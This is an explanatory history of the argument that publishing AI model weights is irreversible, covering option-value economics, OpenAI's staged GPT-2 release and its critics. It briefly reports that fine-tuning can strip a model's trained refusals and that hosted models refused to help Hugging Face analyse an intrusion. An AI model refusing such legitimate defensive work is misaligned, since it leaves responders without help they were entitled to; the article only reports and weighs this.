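# Origins of the argument that releasing model weights cannot be undone, 2019–2023

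## Model weights, and what it means that a release cannot be undone

One way to share an AI model is to publish its weights, the numbers that training produces and that, with matching code, are enough to run it. Anyone who downloads the weights has a working copy, and the developer cannot take it back. This led to an argument in AI governance that publishing weights is a separate, more serious decision than sharing a model in other ways, and should meet a stricter standard. The argument developed between 2019, when the American laboratory OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages, and 2023, when the argument appeared in a group of papers on "frontier AI", their term for highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety.

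The observation that a release cannot be undone is technical and fairly easy to check. The argument based on it is a judgement about what developers ought to do, and it also depends on how much anyone knows about a model's dangers on the day of release, whether a delay would teach them more, and what other developers will do in the meantime.

### What is in the file

A weight is a number in a formula. Someone who fits a straight line to recent house sales ends up with two of them, a slope and a starting value, and can then turn any floor area into a predicted price. A language model does the same kind of thing with billions of numbers. The text goes in as numbers, the program multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and a probability for every possible next fragment of text comes out. During training, another program adjusts the weights over and over, a little each time,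 so that the predictions improve. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accordingly define weights as the values that specify how a model transforms its input into its output. (A foundation model is one with general abilities that people can adapt to many tasks.)

The weights cannot be used without the architecture, which is the code that defines the model's layers and their connections, and inference code, which feeds in a request and runs the calculation. Training code is the separate program that produced the weights.

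A research paper describes how a team built a model, and training code lets the reader repeat the work, given the data and the computers. The remaining obstacle is mostly money. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3, the most powerful foundation model of June 2020, and put the computing cost of the frontier models of 2023 at $10–100 million. Replication, the independent training of an equivalent model, gets cheaper with time. By September 2022 a model as good as GPT-3 could in theory be trained for $450,000, but that is still an amount for an organisation to spend rather than an individual. Someone who has the weights and architecture avoids the expense of training altogether. They may still lack the inference code, but a competent programmer can write it, and it need not match the developer's own.

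The file is also easy to move. Seger and colleagues put the usual size in 2023 at less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. The largest published models are now bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same thing as weights), so even at one byte each the file would take up 2.8 terabytes. Running such a model is harder than copying it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, whereas the smaller of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI published in 2025 runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can therefore run some published models, but few people can run others, at least until somebody with the hardware offers them as a service.

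Anyone with the weights and the hardware to run them needs nothing further from the developer. The model runs without an account or an internet connection. The holder can copy the file for others, build a product on it, or fine-tune it, which means training the model further on new data to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

Publishing the file in this way is an open-weight release, whatever its licence. Most writers in 2019–2023 called it "open-source", a term from software that strictly applies only when the licence meets certain conditions. Meta called its 2023 model Llama 2 open-source, but the licence limited commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, objected. Seger and colleagues set licences aside and use "open-source" for any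 model that the public can obtain at no cost because, they argue, a malicious user will ignore the licence anyway.

Under hosted access, the weights file stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API) and receive answers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places these arrangements on a scale of six levels, from most closed to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. In a staged release, the developer publishes a family of models, or widens access to one model, step by step, so that it can assess each step before taking the next. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, gave the name "structured access" to arrangements that let people use a model while the developer controls how they use it.

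The important boundary on such a scale is the point where the weights become public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can still do before then: update the safety filters, revoke a user's access, watch for patterns of misuse, or shut down the whole system. The developer loses all of these options once the weights are public.

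### The irreversibility claim

The factual claim that a release is irreversible has three parts. After publication, the developer cannot recall the copies, cannot make their holders install a fix, and cannot monitor individual users or cut them off. Writers often combine these in a single phrase, as Seger and colleagues did in 2023 when they wrote that there is no "undo" function, but the three losses are separate and matter in different circumstances.

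People who say a release cannot be undone usually mean that the weights cannot be recalled. The developer and any platform that stores the file can delete their own copies, but not the copies other people have already downloaded, and one remaining copy is enough for the weights to spread again. Commey contrasts weights with the cheap drones used in the war in Ukraine. A drone needs production, logistics and an operator, while anyone can copy weights across the world, and weights are non-rival, meaning that one person's copy takes nothing away from another's.

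A developer may want to repair a model rather than withdraw it. If the model runs on the developer's server, the repair reaches every user at their next request. Once the weights are published, the developer can only release a corrected file and ask people to switch. Some users will never hear about it, and others will have built a product around the old version. Seger and colleagues point out that people who exploit the flaw have an incentive not to switch.

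A company that hosts a model can notice that one account keeps asking for phishing letters and close it without affecting other users. Once the weights are released, requests run on machines the company cannot see. Zhang takes from earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues a list of five properties that distinguish published weights: broader access, easier customisation, local running, the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use. Some of these are hard to have without the others. For example, local running hides a fraudster's requests from the developer, but it also keeps a hospital's patient records off the developer's servers.

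Restricting who may download the weights weakens the claim that a release cannot be undone, but does not refute it. Solaiman calls such gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because the developer cannot fully check whether approved users pass the weights on, though it still creates a barrier. Licences also offer partial protection. A company with an address and a reputation will probably respect one, but Seger and colleagues observe that breaches are hard to trace once a model is free to download. Most users also move to newer models over time, which helps a little, but the developer does not control this, and the users it would most like to stop are the least likely to switch.

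### Removable safeguards are a different point

Discussions of open weights usually also mention that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use. Monitoring and account bans exist only where the developer runs the service, so they don't cover copies that others run. Filters that screen requests or answers are in the code around the model, so someone who writes new inference code can leave them out. The model's trained refusals of certain requests are in the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can remove them.

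Removing safeguards changes what a model will do, whereas the irreversibility claim concerns who controls the copies. If a developer invented refusals that no amount of fine-tuning could remove, it still could not recall the copies, or correct them if somebody found a dangerous ability a year later that no refusal covered. If refusals remained easy to remove but the developer could somehow erase the weights from every disk, it could prevent further misuse after the first serious case. Solaiman notes that attackers can succeed with only the ability to send queries, so a hosted model can also lose its safeguards for a while, but its developer can still withdraw it. Seger and colleagues add that a company offering fine-tuning through an API can at least inspect the data that customers submit.

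Commey's mathematical model of release decisions treats removable safeguards and irreversibility separately. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip default safeguards, though these may still deter casual misusers. The model represents the inability to recall a release as a one-time penalty for harms that arise only because copies persist. In practice the two problems compound each other, since removable safeguards make harm after release more likely and any harm is worse when the release can't be undone.

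### When irreversibility is a reason for caution

Irreversibility alone is not a reason against publishing something, since a published theorem cannot be recalled either. The irreversibility argument is that publishing weights should meet a stricter standard because their release cannot be undone, and anyone who makes this argument needs to explain when irreversibility should count.

Economists developed such an account for forests and wild land in the 1970s. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, studied decisions that permanently destroy something while its future value is still uncertain. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a two-period example in which a forest's owners can preserve it or convert it to farmland. The farm's yield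 is known in advance, but the forest may turn out to be very valuable (it might hold useful genetic information) or much less so.

An ordinary cost-benefit study compares the expected value of converting the forest now with that of preserving it permanently, and picks the larger. It leaves out the option of waiting one period to learn what the forest is worth before choosing. In the OECD's numbers, converting the forest after the wait yields 140 in total, while keeping it yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary. Owners who wait can therefore keep a valuable forest and convert an ordinary one, but those who convert at the start cannot get the 320, whatever they later learn. Immediate conversion is justified only if it beats waiting, which is a harder test than beating permanent preservation.

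The gain from keeping the choice open is the option value. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, and the OECD chapter measures it as the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments. (Environmental economists also use "option value" for a different quantity that depends on people's aversion to risk.) The result holds even for a decision-maker who cares only about expected values, because information is worth something only to people who can still act on it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) state Henry's version of the result, that a rational agent who expects more information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. They tested this on experimental subjects, whose behaviour strongly supported it.

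Delay has option value only when the outcome is uncertain, the action cannot be reversed, and there is a prospect of learning more. The OECD chapter concludes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. Even when all three conditions hold, the value may be modest. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that option value justified somewhat more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

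This reasoning applies beyond forests. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher acknowledged this themselves, since the value comes from uncertainty, information and irreversibility in general. Economists have recently applied the reasoning to firms' adoption of AI, as in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026). The argument about weight release has a similar structure, but that similarity is not evidence that the AI writers of 2019–2023 took the idea from economics. Commey builds an economic model of weight release with an explicit cost for irreversibility, but cites neither of the 1974 papers.

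### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that using a new model for one period is worth +10 to society if the model is safe and −70 if it is harmful, and that the chance of its being harmful is 0.1. The expected value of one period of use is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70 = 2. There are two periods, and it becomes clear after the first whether the model is harmful. These numbers are made up for illustration.

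If the developer publishes the weights at the start, people use the model in both periods even if it proves harmful, and the expected value is 2 + 2 = 4. If the developer offers hosted access that it can revoke, the first period is again worth 2, but in the second the developer keeps a safe model running and switches a harmful one off, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and a total of 11. If the developer waits for one period and then releases the model only if it has proved safe, the first period is worth 0 and the second is worth 9.

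The gap of 7 between revocable access and publication equals the harm that withdrawal averts in the second period (0.1 × 70). By the OECD's measure, the option value of waiting is 9 − 4 = 5.

Publication has a positive expected value here, as it does for any probability of harm below 12.5%, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Because a release cannot be undone, however, there is a stricter standard: immediate publication beats waiting only if the probability of harm is below about 6.7% (one in fifteen). Between these two figures, publishing is better than never releasing the model but worse than waiting to find out.

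The result depends on the assumptions, and two changes to them matter most.

| Expected value over two periods | Truth emerges after period one | Waiting teaches nothing | Someone else publishes an equal model in period two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish weights at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Revocable hosted access | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Wait one period | 9 | 2 | 2 |

In the second column the model's dangers show up only when people use it. A developer who waits learns nothing, faces the same odds when releasing the model in the second period, and loses a period of use. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call independent learning. This assumption fits a forest better than an AI model. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence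 adoption*, argues that the case for faster adoption is generally stronger where regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Economic Policy's summary of this work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that the lesson is useful in practice only if society can still reverse the rollout.

Developers can learn something before release by testing models and having outside experts attack them to find weaknesses, but how much they can learn this way is open to doubt. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the example, waiting is better than immediate publication as long as the chance that it reveals the truth is above 2 in 7, or about 29%. Hosted access does better because the developer learns from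 real use and can still act on what it learns.

The last column weakens the argument more. If another developer publishes an equally capable model in the second period, people get its benefits and dangers whatever the first developer does. Revocable access falls to 2 + 2 = 4, the same as publication, and waiting falls to 2, so delay no longer has an advantage. The relevant risk is the one a release adds to what people could already do, which later writers call marginal risk. Still, waiting remains better than immediate publication until the chance of a rival release passes 5 in 7.

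Rivals sometimes catch up quickly. Commey reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey also objects to treating "people" as one group. If a state agency can steal the weights or find a substitute early and a small firm's security team cannot, withholding the weights delays the defender more than the attacker. Withholding delays a casual wrongdoer with no substitute most of all. The single figure of −70 does not show these differences.

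The value of 11 for revocable access also depends on whether the developer would actually revoke it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from the literature on business investment that a sequence of decisions is a real option only when, among other things, there is a credible right to act and a meaningful decision to make later. A company that makes its money from a hosted model, and does not bear the harm to others, may keep the service running after the bad news arrives. Hosted access is then worth 4, the same as publication.

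The example also assumes that withholding does no lasting damage. The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where spending on control is hard to recover and the warming caused by delay is hard to reverse. Commey allows that controlled access could also cause lasting losses, for instance through political capture or a correlated failure of services that everyone relies on.

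Advocates of openness would also dispute the assumption that a period of hosted use is worth as much as a period of open use. Commey lists privacy, auditing, local control, competition and resilience of service among the benefits open weights can offer beyond hosted access. For example, in July 2026 Hugging Face, whose platform stores many published models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems, and the commercial hosted models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own infrastructure. Commey cautions that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the case does not show how often hosted safeguards obstruct defenders.

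Publishing at once can become the best choice if open use is worth more than hosted use, but the difference has to be large. If a period of open use of a safe model is worth 14 rather than 10, and the harm is unchanged, publishing at once is worth 2 × (0.9 × 14 − 7) = 11.2, slightly more than permanent hosting at 11. But the developer could also host the model for one period and publish the weights in the second if nothing has gone wrong, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 14 = 14.6. Publishing at once is better than this only when a period of open use is worth more than about 17.8, nearly 80% more than a period of hosted use.

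## 2018 to 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

Researchers had begun to question openness in AI before any developer had to decide whether to withhold a language model. In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that sharing research looks mostly beneficial in the short and medium term but could later intensify competition between developers, making it harder for them to slow down for safety. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, described how criminals, propagandists and states might exploit the technology. Among other things, it suggested that the field rethink its norms of openness, beginning with risk assessments before publication in the most sensitive areas.

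In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI similarly expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety and policy would become more important. The statement covers publishing in general and does not single out trained models. Ten months later, OpenAI had a trained model that it did not want to publish, and it quoted the Charter in the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

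### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep quality up, OpenAI used only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points. Given an opening line, GPT-2 continued it in a similar style. About half of its samples were reasonable on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and some passages described fires burning under water.

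OpenAI had trained four sizes of GPT-2. In February 2019 it published the smallest, along with a research paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the three larger sets of weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI first reported that the two smallest versions had 117 million and 345 million parameters, then changed the counts to 124 million and 355 million, so both pairs of numbers appear in writing from 2019.

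| 2019 | Weights published | What came with them | Weights still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | Research paper, code for generating text | 355M, 774M, 1.5B |
| May | 355M | About 250,000 sample outputs per model and setting, part of the training text, a simple detector | 774M, 1.5B |
| August | 774M | Report on release strategies, template for sharing agreements | 1.5B |
| November | 1.5B | Stronger detector, updated report | None |

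OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It said there might be others it could not yet anticipate, and it had little idea how likely any of them was. That June, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told the House intelligence committee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) that the laboratory did not know how to produce systematic evidence about the threat or weigh it against the model's usefulness to scientists. OpenAI chose caution, partly to start a conversation about what AI researchers should publish.

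In May OpenAI named its method staged release and said the gradual steps gave people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage. It said that before publishing the 355M model it had considered factors including how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help the model needed, what uses had turned up so far, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to train and publish an equivalent model. OpenAI thought many groups could already build a system as capable as the 355M model.

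Alongside the staged release, OpenAI gave selected outside researchers private access to the larger models while the public had only the smaller ones. It called this partnership-based sharing. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believe generated disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether its output could still be detected after fine-tuning.

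*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, summarises the contract. A partner could use the model only for approved internal research and could not share it. It had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. OpenAI could also give a partner a secure interface for generating text instead of the model itself, an early and very small form of hosted access. Each contract took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and her colleagues doubted that one standard agreement would ever suit everyone. Solaiman later drew up the six-level scale of release options.

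### The evidence behind each step

Much of what OpenAI learned between releases concerned fake news. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a real *New York Times* article and had each of the three larger versions write 20 continuations. They picked the three or four most readable from each set and asked people whether the articles were credible. In its August post, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper. About 66% found the 355M model's articles credible, and around 75% found those from the 774M and 1.5B models credible, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. One article from the 774M model scored higher than the real one.

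Kreps and McCain were imitating a propaganda office in which someone generates text and discards the bad attempts, so the percentages describe GPT-2's best output. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, and it published the 774M model in the same post, citing the lack of visible misuse, the useful applications people had already built, and its work with partners. But if the 774M model's best articles were about as believable as the 1.5B model's, the August release already provided most of what a propagandist with an editor would want.

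In the last step, Kreps and McCain used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray text such as advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers scaled the total to a score out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model.

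The last difference was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more respondents. The largest model also received more perfect marks, 19 from its 200 readers compared with 14 for the 774M model. Many respondents complained that they could not follow the logic of a story. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said a machine had written it.

OpenAI treated the small gain in credibility as a reason to publish the 1.5B model in November, an early appeal to marginal risk. This comparison is weaker when the earlier releases are the developer's own, because each release permanently raises the baseline. The 1.5B model scored only 0.19 points above the 774M model, but 0.84 above the 355M model, which had been the best public version until August. Comparing each model only with the one before sets no limit on the total increase in risk, so a developer could reach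 a dangerous model through a series of small increments. Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-2.

Detection was a second concern, because fake text does less damage if platforms can filter it out. OpenAI's first detector, from May, used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. When tested on equal amounts of genuine and generated text, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was 88% accurate for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When the models were limited to the 40 most likely next words at each step, which makes their text more predictable, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. By November OpenAI had fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa, into a detector that identified about 95% of the largest model's text.

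None of this reached the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI had estimated in August a detector would probably need in real use. Accuracy must be this high because most text on a platform is genuine. If people write a million genuine posts a day, for example, a 5% false positive rate would flag 50,000 of them, and a 0.1% rate would still flag 1,000. Attackers can also adapt. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used the original model to detect the results, accuracy fell from between 83% and 85% to 76%. Tools gave human readers useful but limited help. Solaiman and colleagues cite one that highlights statistically odd words, which raised untrained people's accuracy from 54% to 72%. They expected platforms to rely more on metadata, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

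Poor detection was an argument both for and against publication. Defenders need samples of a model's output, and ideally the model itself, to train a good detector. The developers of Grover, a similar language model built to study fake news, argued for releasing large generators for this reason. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the benefits but replied that release also enables misuse and that defences can be beaten. In November OpenAI published the 1.5B weights partly to help people detect GPT-2's output, and acknowledged that publishing its detector would also help adversaries evade it.

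Middlebury's experiment tested fine-tuning, which requires the weights or equivalent access. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected manifestos, speeches and other texts from four ideologies (white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. They prompted every copy with the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of the answer as the next prompt, repeated this three times and joined the results, collecting about 50 such texts per ideology. Keyword counts and automatic clustering showed that each copy had picked up the vocabulary and themes of its source material. The imitation sometimes failed, as when the white supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity before it returned to attacking Islam.

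The three researchers also ran a small sample through Grover's public detector, which labelled most of the fine-tuned text as human. But it almost never labelled human text as machine-written, so they argued that even a few machine-written labels on one account would justify suspicion. They showed that fine-tuning makes ideologically consistent text easy to produce, but did not test whether it persuades anybody. They planned to test later whether experts could distinguish it from human writing.

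OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and by consulting security experts and officials. People on those forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed much of the discussion to press coverage of its own announcement. It found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

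The strength of this evidence depends on which malicious actors the monitoring could detect. Solaiman and colleagues divide them into low-skilled people, programmers who can build a product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. Forum monitoring can catch the first two. Solaiman and colleagues say that it does not rule out misuse by state-scale actors, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They also did not disclose exactly how they monitored, saying that the people they were watching would move elsewhere, so outsiders could not check the method.

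### Why begin with the smallest model

OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish the models from smallest to largest if it could have recalled the weights. The important question was whether the 1.5B model was dangerous, and OpenAI could then have answered it most directly by publishing that model, watching what people did with it, and withdrawing it at the first bad sign.

The invented numbers used earlier (+10 for a period with a safe model, −70 with a harmful one, a 0.1 chance of harm, two periods) illustrate the difference. Suppose the developer also has a smaller version that shares any flaw in the large one but is less capable, so a period of use is worth +2 if the model is safe and −8 if it is harmful. The developer publishes the small version first, and publishes the large one in the second period only if the small one has caused no harm. The first period is worth 0.9 × 2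 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. The second is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2, because a harmful small model would stay in circulation. The total is 9.2.

| Expected value over two periods | Use reveals whether the models are harmful | Use reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the large model at once | 4 | 4 |
| Publish the small model, then the large one unless the small one proves harmful | 9.2 | 3 |
| Publish the large model at once, if weights could be recalled | 11 | 4 |

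Releasing a smaller model first is much better than publishing everything at once if released weights cannot be recalled, but worse if they can. Staged release also answers the main objection to simply waiting, that a developer may learn nothing from a model nobody uses. It produces evidence from real use while risking only the harm the smaller model could do.

Even if a developer could recall a released model, it could still have reason to release a small one first. If the large model's harm were −90 instead of −70, its first period would be worth 0, less than the small model's 1, so starting small would be better even with recall. Some damage would still be permanent, because withdrawing a model does not undo its effect on people who have already read a fake story. Releasing models from smallest to largest therefore makes sense only if something cannot be taken back, and when a developer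 publishes the weights, that includes the model itself.

As the second column shows, staging delays the benefits and protects nobody if the small model's record is no guide to the large one. In this example, staging is better than immediate publication only if the small model has more than about a 16% chance of revealing the truth. The value is also 3 if another developer publishes an equally good large model in the second period.

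OpenAI had reason to doubt that the smaller models were a reliable guide to how the 1.5B model would be misused. Credibility increased with model size, at least up to 774M, and OpenAI thought that more coherent output would make misuse more likely. Spammers who had ignored the smaller models might use a more coherent one, so several months with little sign of misuse of the 124M and 355M models were weaker evidence about the 1.5B model than the same record for that model would have been. The private partnerships partly made up for this, since the Cornell surveys tested the 1.5B model before its release.

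### What OpenAI wrote about taking a release back

All this reasoning presupposes that publication is permanent. OpenAI's own explanations of the GPT-2 decision left that premise unstated.

In February OpenAI justified the delay as a way to gain time. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding the weights would initially limit how many did and give the AI community longer to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. Its explanation of staged release in May was also about time. A reader can easily infer that time before publication is valuable because nobody can reverse publication, but OpenAI did not write that.

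Clark gave Congress a similar account in June. He said staged release let OpenAI introduce a technology slowly while monitoring its use and spread and adjusting its view of the threat. He also told the committee that controlling the diffusion of AI capabilities is "difficult-by-default". This resembles the irreversibility claim, but Clark was talking about techniques that many developers share and publish because their community rewards them for it. The spread of those techniques would be hard to control even if every individual model could be recalled.

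Brundage, who had joined OpenAI by then, came closest to making the argument. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview from the day of the GPT-2 announcement, he listed features of AI that policymakers could be fairly confident about, including that "once you've trained the system, it's easy to produce copies of it". He said this had implications for how to release a system, "like our decision today". He did not say that a developer cannot get the copies back, although that follows once strangers hold them.

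The arrangements described in the later documents reflect the assumption that a release could not be undone. In August 2019 OpenAI planned to publish the 1.5B model within a few months. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change that plan, but did not suggest that malicious use might lead it to withdraw the 774M model. OpenAI could, by contrast, revoke its partners' access. Their contracts ended automatically after the evaluation period, and either side could end them earlier on 30 days' notice.

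Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI wanted to prevent "premature publication" while letting outsiders contribute to the risk analysis. They use nearly the same term when they observe that each additional partner makes it more likely that a hack or a leak will release a model too early. The word "premature" implies that timing matters, and timing would matter far less if the publisher could undo the release. A reader can infer from this wording that a release cannot be undone, but the 2019 report does not state that claim, and it argues for caution mainly from uncertainty about misuse.

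By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers published larger language models between August and November. In its November post OpenAI acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate language models without getting the weights from the developer. It kept to its schedule anyway, to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". The final delay therefore served mainly to demonstrate a procedure that OpenAI hoped developers of more powerful systems would use, rather than to restrict access to the model.

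### Clark's assessment five years later

In June 2024, Clark, who had since moved to the rival laboratory Anthropic, revisited the decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark 2024). He wrote that all the uses on the February 2019 list, good and bad, had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that the effects had so far been less significant than OpenAI feared. He thought the most disruptive use was probably low-grade content generated to make money online, which was not on the list.

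Clark attributed part of the error to how OpenAI had imagined misuse. It had asked what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, but few organisations had comparable skills and money. Misuse spread when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT arrived and people no longer needed any expertise. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had run so few experiments. Its tests of synthetic news against real news gave the discussion some grounding, but it had no evidence to support the warning about impersonation.

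Clark questions whether anyone learned much from the waiting, though he does not dispute that a release is permanent. If the serious harms came years later, from better models with easier interfaces, nine months of watching GPT-2 could not have revealed them, and the quiet forums of 2019 were weak evidence about language models in general. They may still have been decent evidence about GPT-2 itself, the model OpenAI had to decide whether to release, and publishing the 1.5B version seems to have done little harm.

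He also suspects that the slow release backfired. Other developers built and published comparable models to correct OpenAI's departure from the norm, and he thinks there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published the weights. He may be right, but no one can check, and the number of replications is an odd measure of success. If the full model had been online since February, hardly anyone would have needed to replicate it, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could have started immediately.

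Finally, Clark argues that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. He cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubles it to be safe. He roughly calculates that the same training cost $250 in 2024 and doubles that too, which gives a 200-fold drop in price. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of that class at about $20.

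The falling cost is a strong argument against withholding a model permanently, but a much weaker one against delaying its release. At a steady rate, a 200-fold fall over five years halves the cost about every eight months. The $100,000 cost in February 2019 would have fallen to roughly $45,000 by November, still too much for most of the low-skilled people whose forum posts OpenAI's monitors had been reading.

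## 2019: Replications, criticism and early explicit statements of the claim

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later recalled that people in AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's announcement as an attempt to start a norm. Many machine-learning researchers saw it as a deliberate bid for media attention, and felt that the decision made OpenAI's work harder to replicate and verify. Critics argued that withholding GPT-2 would achieve little, because other people would soon train the same model, and would do some damage in the meantime. They said little about whether a developer can take back a release.

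### The case for publishing GPT-2

A day after the charge of hype, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, tried to work out what effect the decision would have (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*). He estimated the cost of reproducing GPT-2, which had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous language model. That model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so someone in a hurry would need about 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, and perhaps twice that after failed attempts. A more patient group could buy eight processors and finish in ten months for about $20,000.

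Howard concluded that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to produce a copy, and he welcomed the delay. Computer security researchers who find a flaw usually warn the people affected before publishing the details. An attack that comes without such a warning is called a zero-day, and Howard did not want AI researchers to treat zero-days as normal.

But he also thought the price would keep out the wrong people. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily spend $100,000, but most people who might help detect it could not. He remained undecided, because publishing the model would bring malicious use sooner, while withholding it would leave fewer defences and less understanding.

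Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, published an open letter there titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He accepted that governments must restrict materials and knowledge for the most dangerous destructive technologies. But he thought refusing to publish was not enough on its own, even for these, because somebody else would make the same discovery within years, if not months.

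He argued that deceptive technologies call for the opposite treatment because they lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs when few people knew that photographs could be faked. Thirty years after Photoshop's release, high-school students could fake a picture, and society was relatively unscathed.

Hugh Zhang argued that publishing GPT-2 would spread the awareness that protects people. It would also let researchers check OpenAI's claims and build on the model, as was usual in the field. He accepted that a particularly dangerous deceptive technology might justify a short delay between publishing the paper and the code. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was such a case, he wanted it to commit to a specific release date in the near future.

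The Photoshop argument supports publicity more clearly than it supports publishing weights. Before anyone outside OpenAI had the full model, readers had already learned from the company's announcement and the press coverage that a machine could write plausible news. Hugh Zhang answered that announcements reach only specialists, and that everybody else learns from the websites and artworks people build on published models. That is plausible, but a public demonstration on the developer's own server could have some of the same effect.

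Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grass-roots support. Fake comments supporting the repeal of American net-neutrality rules were detected because almost all of them followed the same format, and using human writers to vary them was slow and expensive. GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments at once, and short comments do not need the coherence that its long articles lacked.

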